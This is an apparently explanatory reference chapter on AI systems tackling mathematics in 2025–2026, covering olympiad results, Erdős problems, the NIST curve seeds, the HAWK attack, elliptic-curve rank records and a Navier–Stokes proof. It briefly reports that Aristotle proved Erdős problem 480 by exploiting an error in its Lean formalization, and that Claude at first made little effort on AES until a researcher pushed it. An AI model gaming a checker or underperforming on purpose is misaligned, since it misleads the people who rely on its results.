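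The main step is to show that if n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's edge contains 3n − 3 points, and any line that is not a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few. Removing the line along the side leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, which can be checked by hand.

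Epoch AI found that Gemini and OpenAI's model needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, and suggests that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes it obvious to people. Aristotle also avoided the geometric argument and used permutations instead.

In December 2025 ByteDance released Seed Prover 1.5, which proved the first five problems in 16.5 hours, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Releases Math Reasoning Model Seed Prover 1.5* (2025). This result is weaker evidence than the July results because solutions had been public for months by then.

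### Problem 6

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 × 2,025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The tiles may differ in size but cannot overlap.

A natural first attempt leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the rest of each row with strips. The top and bottom rows need one strip each and every other row needs two, for a total of 4,048. On a 4 × 4 grid, the same method takes six tiles, but five are enough:

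```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Each letter marks one tile, and the dots are uncovered squares. Larger versions of this pinwheel pattern reduce the total for the full grid to 2,112 tiles. Contestants then had to prove that no arrangement could use fewer.

According to Epoch AI, no language model found the right number in 2025. It considered the problem a severe test of abstraction, creativity and the ability to sustain a long argument. Chen had rated only two other olympiad problems since 2000 at 50. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the failure ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

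Epoch AI was equally cautious about the five successes. Problem 3, the hardest of them, concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). Setting b equal to a shows that f(a) divides a^a, and trying prime numbers leads to most of the rest of the solution. Models could already solve problems of this kind, so Epoch AI saw the gold medals mainly as progress in reliability. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 a year earlier. The 2025 contest had no problem at that level, so it could not test whether general language models had caught up.

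Others commented on what the medals meant for research. Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called a prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year "pure fantasy". The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while research can take years, but he allowed that the remaining obstacles might soon disappear. In November 2026, sixteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with the company's model Claude. A later section describes the proof.

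### Perfect scores in 2026

At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), reported perfect scores of 42. Xiaohongshu said that its model dots-note-3.0 worked without human help and that the organisers received its solutions for grading. According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the companies got the problems after the students had finished the exam, and the companies had to submit their answers within a time limit. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

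The investor Deedy Das ran a separate test and reported full marks for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter test that gave a proof 7 points if it was complete and none otherwise. Another model audited each proof, and three former medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, but weaker models failed problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

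*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a system of cooperating agents solved formal versions of all six problems, once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose parameters are public.

Epoch AI's interpretation of problem 6 is compatible with these results because it described only what models could do in 2025. The broader interpretation, that the failure showed a lasting barrier, proved wrong within a year. The 2026 problems were different, so the perfect scores do not directly show that a model could have solved the 2025 problem 6 unaided. But about one contestant in a hundred had a perfect score in each year, which suggests that solving the whole exam was similarly hard.

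### What an unseen problem can show

Like AlphaProof's olympiad results, the medals belong in the first grade of this reference's novelty scale, because the problem setters already had solutions. Some of the proofs were unusual. For example, ByteDance Seed reported that Seed-Prover's proof of problem 5 differed from the published human solutions, though it confirmed an answer that people already had.

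An OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* stressed that the model was "a next-word prediction machine" working without tools, and that it had produced proofs for hard, new problems. No solutions to these problems were public when the companies trained their models, so a language model that could only repeat text it had seen should have failed.

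This is a good argument against the simple view that models only copy. A model could have learned from older problems to try prime numbers, for instance, but it still had to recognise that the technique applied and connect the steps into a complete proof. The argument is weaker against the imitation ceiling, because a model under that ceiling could still solve new problems as well as the best people can. Both companies had also used reinforcement learning, so their models were no longer trained only to predict human text.

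## Erdős problems: separating new proofs from forgotten ones

Companies and hobbyists have tried language models on open research problems, mostly those of Paul Erdős. Many of the answers had been found before, although an open problem, unlike an olympiad problem, is supposed to have no solution yet.

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many about whole numbers and networks. Some carried prizes, from $10 to thousands of dollars. The questions were scattered across more than a thousand papers until 2023, when the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On 17 October 2026, the site had 1,221 problems, 576 resolved and 645 open, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

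Bloom warns that the label "open" on his site "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and advises readers to search the literature before putting much effort into a problem. According to Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the label in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one.

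### The GPT-5 announcement of October 2025

In autumn 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339. It concerns sets of whole numbers for which every large enough integer is a sum of at most r members. Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a positive share of all integers. Their question appears in a 100-page paper that has been cited about 700 times, and any of the citing works might contain the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the published solution on the first attempt.

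Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then ran similar searches on every problem the site listed as open and found published solutions to ten. Sellke's post accurately described these problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

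Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing proofs, written by people, in papers that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

The searches were still impressive because they found solutions that a keyword search would have had little chance of finding. A 1984 paper settles problem 515 through a more general theorem, uses different vocabulary, and never mentions Erdős. The solution to problem 1043 is a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved" in the following months, mostly through literature searches of this kind.

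### Problem 124: a proof of the easier version

At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Harmonic's Aristotle. Within hours it produced a proof that Lean accepted. Nguyễn asked on Lean Zulip whether this was a big deal (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025), and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

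The problem starts from whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < d_r, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(d_r − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

A lot depends on whether d⁰ = 1 counts as a power. If it does, there is a short proof:

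1. Put all the powers of all the bases in one list, in increasing order, and let x be any entry larger than 1.
2. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the usual formula for a geometric series.
3. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because of the condition on the reciprocals. So no entry exceeds the total of the smaller entries by more than 1.
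4. A known theorem, Brown's criterion, says that sums from such a list reach every positive integer.

For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, and 6 is 1 + 1 + 4.

Without the 1s, the sum of the smaller entries can be too small, and step 3 fails. The bases also must have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. Erdős and three co-authors conjectured that the answer is still yes under that extra condition, but they proved it only for the bases 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle proved the version with the 1s.

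The confusion goes back to Erdős, who stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Apparently nobody had noticed that, without this hypothesis, the problem follows from Brown's criterion. Bloom's site now lists two questions and credits Aristotle with the easier one. There is still some doubt about which version Erdős meant in the later papers.

A faulty translation into Lean can have the same effect. Baez notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by using an error in the formalization, which makes that proof a checker exploit.

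### Problem 728: a new result by familiar methods

Problem 728 is about how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·k! without remainder, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For example, with a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2, and 10!·2! is exactly 12 times 7!·5!. Very large values of a and b give huge gaps for trivial reasons, so an interesting version has to keep both somewhat below n. The wording on the site left this restriction vague.

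*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the proof came about. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Other users of the Erdős Problems site objected that the proof settled only one reading of the question, and agreed on a better one. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. GPT-5.2 Pro answered that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle turned the new argument into a Lean proof. People had chosen the problem and fixed its meaning, but Barreto confirmed that nobody had supplied a mathematical idea.

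The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The proof compares the two coefficients by counting how many times each prime p divides each one. By Kummer's theorem, p divides C(2m, m) exactly as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 5, the binary sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and 2 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice.

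A suitable m therefore needs many carries in every prime base up to 2k, and none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k may be divisible by an unusually high power of any of these primes. Larger primes require no extra conditions. The proof counts the numbers between M and 2M that fail either condition for some prime. For large M, this count is smaller than the number of integers in the range, so at least one m works. For any chosen multiple of log n, this gives infinitely many examples whose gap is close to that multiple.

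The forum user KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for an earlier solution to this one and found none, but closely related work did exist. In 2015, Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem to show that, for any fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. When forum users asked about the new proof, Pomerance replied that modifying the 2015 argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. Pomerance then wrote this up, with a slightly stronger bound than the one in Sothanaphan's general version.

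Tao classified problem 728 as solved "more or less autonomously" by AI. Nobody had found the result in the literature, although similar results with similar proofs were there. It belongs in the third grade of this reference's novelty scale. Within a week, AI had also solved problems 729 and 401, both of which needed only small changes to the same argument.

### Seven hundred attempts

Ten days before the announcement about problem 728, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had posted another AI proof, this one of problem 333. They had learned not to tell GPT-5.2 that a problem was unsolved, because it made little progress when told this. Barreto believed problem 333 was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

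In early December, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had already tried all 700 problems then open on the site. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers. Aletheia checked its own work in ordinary language, without Lean, and people did the rest of the checking.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
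| Answers that Aletheia's verifier considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 5 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask. Of the other 13, five pointed to a published solution, three were rediscoveries, and five were apparently new. Only two of the new answers were full solutions, to problems 652 and 1051, and the solution to 652 follows immediately from published results. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. The five apparently new answers amount to 0.7 per cent of all problems tried, and the two full solutions to 0.3 per cent.

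### The running tally

Tao set up a public wiki page to record what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to 30 June 2026, when updates stopped:

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, with no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alone, with comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
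| People and AI together | 116 |
| Literature search by AI | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |

"AI alone" means that the wiki's editors judged the human contribution not significant. Not all 57 problems in the top row have new solutions, because the page also includes partial, incorrect and unverified results. A problem can also move down a row if further searching finds comparable earlier work. If the top two rows do not overlap, they hold 81 problems, and people have found comparable earlier work for 24 of them, or about 30 per cent.

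The wiki can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out most of the failures. Tao said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." Calculating a rate requires a study that fixes its list of problems in advance. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5 per cent. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that these nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems. Four of the seven were unambiguously solved. Whether a fifth was solved depends on what "density" means, and the last two are still open because the system had proved only some parts or a variant.

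### How reliable a literature search is

Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not someone has already published it, so somebody has to search the literature separately. Feng and colleagues found this harder than checking the mathematics. They counted nine new solutions before they finished searching and asking outside experts, and five afterward, which they regard as an upper limit.

A successful search is easy to trust, because anyone can read the paper it finds. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, which Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. People eventually found some solutions where few would look. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known of Erdős's question, answers problem 1089. A counterexample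 from 1947 disproves the conjecture in problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later.

A model can also reproduce a proof without identifying it as already published. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code they had wondered about for years. After several false starts, it gave an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they found a matching construction themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the question from scratch, it found Alon's paper.

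Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied its three rediscovered solutions from a paper it had looked up, but they could not rule out that it had learned them in training. OpenAI's August 2026 results also drew complaints about attribution, which a later section covers.

Old answers are common outside Bloom's site too. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a large AI search through questions about Banach spaces, a topic in analysis. The literature already contained answers to about 140 of the questions and implied answers to about 115 more.

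Feng and colleagues suspect that AI keeps rediscovering existing solutions because the problems it solved were so easy. A human author might not have thought such a solution worth publishing, or might have left it inside a more general theorem. If so, failing to find an earlier solution should be stronger evidence that a proof is new when the problem is famous, because many specialists would have noticed a solution.

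### Problems that specialists had tried to solve

Bloom had criticised using the whole site to test AI, because the problems differ so much in difficulty and many were obscure. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that would each merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no internet access, and Lean checked the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

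GPT-6 Astra reached five with more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of the five was problem 1, about sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of 2 are an example, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give sixteen different sums. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of members. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, apparently with the same argument both times.

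Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a hard problem may be solved by a small change to known methods, and that experts will need time to judge how much in these five proofs is new. They are more definite about three earlier AI solutions, to problems 90, 146 and 183, which they call "a watershed moment". Those problems were famous and already had many papers and partial results.

Problem 90, the unit distance problem, dates from 1946 and is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than a fixed multiple of n such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model constructed a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied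 to the problem before.

Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Timothy Gowers wrote there that it would deserve immediate acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". Within weeks people had improved the result substantially. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Quanta Magazine reports that the original question, about integers, is still open. Because others have already used its ideas, the unit distance proof has a good claim to the fourth grade of novelty.

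## Cryptography and elliptic curves: results checked by a direct computation

In 2026, people working with Anthropic's Claude obtained three results that a program can check by running a calculation. Claude worked out where some unexplained numbers in US cryptography standards came from, found a weakness in a proposed signature scheme, and produced two record-breaking elliptic curves. These results were easier to confirm than the Erdős proofs, which Lean or an expert had to check step by step.

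### The origin of the seeds

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Many signature systems use an elliptic curve, which is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. In cryptography, the arithmetic usually wraps around at a large prime number.

In 2000 the US standards institute NIST adopted a set of curves for ECDSA, now the most widely used signature standard of this kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a 20-byte number, called a seed, for each curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. A hash function turns each seed into another number, which determines B.

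The hash was supposed to make the curves trustworthy. Because it is one-way, nobody could start from a weak curve and calculate a seed for it. But the NSA could have tried seed after seed until one gave a weak curve. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the agency, about a million attempts would be enough.

Schneier on Security's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* recounts the usual story that Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the NIST seeds by hashing a joke, some variation of "Give Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023 without leaving a record of the wording. Later that year the cryptographer Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the original sentences. Anyone could have tested a guess by hashing it and comparing the result with a seed. A single match would have settled the question, because a wrong sentence has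 about one chance in 10^48 of matching.

Nobody found a match, because the story was wrong. The seeds came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and Claude solved it in under half an hour (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*).

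The generator stores a number X below 2^48. At each step it replaces X with the remainder of

25,214,903,917 · X + 11

after division by 2^48. The NSA's program took one byte from each step, tried each group of 20 bytes as a seed, and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) reports that Claude recognised the generator from a pattern in the leading bits. It then recovered the value of X with LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Anyone who knows X can run the generator backwards to its starting value and read off the time.

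Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate program that confirmed the answer. It uses six clock times between May 1997 and April 1998 to reproduce ten published seeds, including those of all five NIST curves that use prime numbers. For the popular curve P-256, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

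Coincidence is practically ruled out. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the ten seeds came after the 7,026th attempt, so the recipe could have produced about 440 billion strings in that period, out of roughly 10^48 possible ones. The chance that any given seed would be among them by accident is about 3 in 10^37.

The match doesn't explain why the NSA published only about half of the suitable seeds that the recipe yields. Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions, which may be due to a bug. To allow for them, Valsorda assumes that the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, which gives about a billion (2^30) options. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve, but it would have needed about 2^70 options. Valsorda concludes that the NSA could not have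 used their technique and had too little freedom to build in any similar backdoor.

Claude could not have copied this answer, because the public record contained only a false one, the story about the joke. But programmers had used `drand48` for decades, and cryptographers knew how to recover the state of such a generator. People could have solved the puzzle with the same methods if they had not been looking for a sentence.

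### The weakness in HAWK

In 2022 NIST asked for new signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers, which could one day break ECDSA. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

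The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a small version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions are still impractical, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Claude found one by working together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

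The Anthropic researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Most of the researcher's advice was about project management, such as how Claude should keep track of its ideas.

To test the attack, Anthropic's program recovers a working key, signs a message with it and has NIST's reference software check the signature (The Hacker News, 2026). This is direct evidence of a break, since a signature scheme is meant to stop anyone without the secret key from signing messages. But the program handles only HAWK-256, and the estimates for larger versions rest on mathematical analysis.

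In the same project, Claude also improved an attack on a version of AES weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but the attacker would need to have about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted, so nobody can carry it out. Claude developed it in about a week, but two researchers, who had no test they could run, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

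The AES work also needed human encouragement. Claude at first made little effort, on the grounds that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher supplied no mathematics but repeatedly told it to look for something new and worth publishing. Barreto had noticed a similar problem with GPT-5.2 and the Erdős problems.

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but Anthropic points out that this would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Two years of review is limited evidence that a scheme is secure. In an earlier NIST competition, a candidate called SIKE turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

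### The race for high rank

Mathematicians also study elliptic curves with ordinary arithmetic, looking for rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. A line through two rational points usually meets the curve at a third, which is also rational. One rational point can be enough to find another by using the tangent, the line that just touches the curve at that point. On y² = x³ − 2, the tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000).

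The rank of an elliptic curve is the number of independent rational points needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite set. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large, and the record rose slowly until 2026:

| Date | Rank at least | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
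| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Anyone claiming a record publishes the equation and a list of points. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, which posed rank 30 as a challenge for AI, accepts only exact whole numbers and fractions. A computer first confirms that each point satisfies the equation. To test whether the points are independent, it can calculate the regulator, which is zero if some points depend on the others and positive otherwise. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* lists a regulator of about 5.5 × 10^39 for the rank-31 curve, too far from zero for rounding error to plausibly explain.

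As with cap sets, the check proves only a lower bound, here on the rank, because the curve might have further independent points that nobody has found. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the rank-32 curve has rank exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold, one of which is a general form of the Riemann hypothesis.

Finding such a curve is far harder than checking it. Andrej Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the rank-32 curve with its 32 points. The curve's two large coefficients have 71 and 106 digits, so nobody could find it by trying coefficients one after another. The 2024 record came from cross sections of higher-dimensional objects, as Bischoff explains in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. A typical method of this kind starts with a surface whose cross sections are elliptic curves that all have many independent points. A computer then searches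 these curves for the rare ones with even more.

Alpöge and Howell found the curves of rank 30 and 31 within a few days, using an unreleased version of Claude and a fairly simple prompt. Bischoff notes that both already knew the subject well. The previous increase in the record rank, by one, had taken 18 years.

Epoch AI had hoped that an AI solution would come from a useful new idea. The records alone aren't enough to show whether Claude had such an idea, because a curve and its points prove the rank but don't show how anyone found them. The records also don't settle whether ranks have a limit. Elkies and Klagsbrun, working with Li, regained the record within two months.

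### Guidance, search and known methods

| | Seeds | HAWK | Ranks 30 and 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human guidance | An employee posed the question and left out the popular theory | A researcher from another field managed the work | Two people who knew the subject wrote a fairly simple prompt |
| Time | Under half an hour | About 60 hours | Two records within a few days |
| Known methods used | LLL and a common random number generator | A proof that a suitable symmetry would allow an attack | Unclear from the curves alone |
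| What was new | The origin of the seeds | The symmetry and the attack based on it | The curves |

Running time is a poor measure of how much each result depended on search. The difficult part of finding the seeds was suspecting the right kind of generator, and a standard calculation then gave the answer. People who tested joke sentences could have continued forever without success because their hypothesis was wrong. The rank records probably depended more on search, since the usual methods look for exceptional curves among a vast number of ordinary ones. With HAWK, Claude knew from the earlier proof what to look for but not where to find it.

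The rank records belong in the second grade of this reference's novelty scale. The seeds and the HAWK attack fit best in the third, since Claude answered open questions with largely existing methods. The HAWK symmetry could move up if cryptographers used the idea elsewhere, but Anthropic says the attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect the other signature schemes NIST is considering.

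## The Navier–Stokes proof and the question of where its ideas came from

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to predict the flow of air, water and blood, can break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether they can. A short calculation can't confirm such a proof the way it can confirm points on an elliptic curve, so OpenAI released a Lean version with it. The proof started a dispute because two mathematicians working on closely related problems had put their drafts into an OpenAI product.

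### What the proof settles

The equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid that has no smallest part. For a fluid of density 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a moving bit of fluid. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without the friction term ν∆u, these become the Euler equations.

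A singularity, or blowup, occurs if the speed somewhere grows without bound in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how that can happen. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and has no value at time 1. In a fluid, the term (u·∇)u can cause growth in a similar way, while friction counteracts it. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order.

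Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, allowed a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Repeating | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |

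The proof establishes C and D, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). For every positive viscosity, it constructs a flow that starts from rest and speeds up without limit while its energy stays bounded. The proof leaves A and B open because they concern fluids with no outside force, and such a fluid would never move if it started from rest.

A force makes blowup easier to arrange, because one can choose a velocity that blows up and solve the first equation for f. Usually f then blows up too, so the breakdown comes from an infinite force imposed on the fluid. The hard part is choosing a flow whose large terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

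OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, shrinking as it speeds up. The shrinking keeps the energy finite. For example, if a vortex halved in every direction while its speed doubled, it would have an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit volume, so its total energy would halve.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the result has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The institute's rules would in any case require publication and a wait of at least two years, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026).

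### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it had been training since 28 August. Many copies of the model worked as agents, which could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI describes the search as follows:

1. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B and others received C and D.
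2. The researchers also posed easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force.
3. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts.
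5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 reached a proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

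In this account, Lean was used only after the agents had found their proof. The agents could run code, so they may have tested some steps automatically, but OpenAI does not mention a checker that scored their attempts. Language models and people seem to have decided which ideas to pursue. The search therefore differed from AlphaProof's, in which Lean tested every tactic. OpenAI does not explain how it trained the model, and a checker may have been important in that training.

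### The approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Most recent work on blowup relied on computer simulation. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found strong evidence of a singularity. Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead used mathematical analysis without computers in a 2021 doctoral dissertation. Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, the dissertation's supervisor, then developed the method together.

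Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, outlines their strategy. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where N(u) is the force needed to produce the flow u. The construction then has four steps:

1. Start with a smooth flow u, which needs the force N(u).
2. Near the intended time of blowup, add a rapidly oscillating correction v. The force changes by N(u + v) − N(u).
3. Choose v so that this change is very small, even though v itself is fairly large.
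4. Repeat with faster and faster oscillations, so that the flow blows up in the limit but the force does not.

Keeping the force finite is easier than keeping it smooth, because differentiating a wave multiplies its size by its frequency. Suppose the nth change to the force has frequency 10ⁿ and size 10⁻²ⁿ. The changes have a finite sum, and so do their first derivatives, which have size 10⁻ⁿ. But the second derivatives all have size 1, so their sizes add up to infinity. For a smooth force, the changes must shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows.

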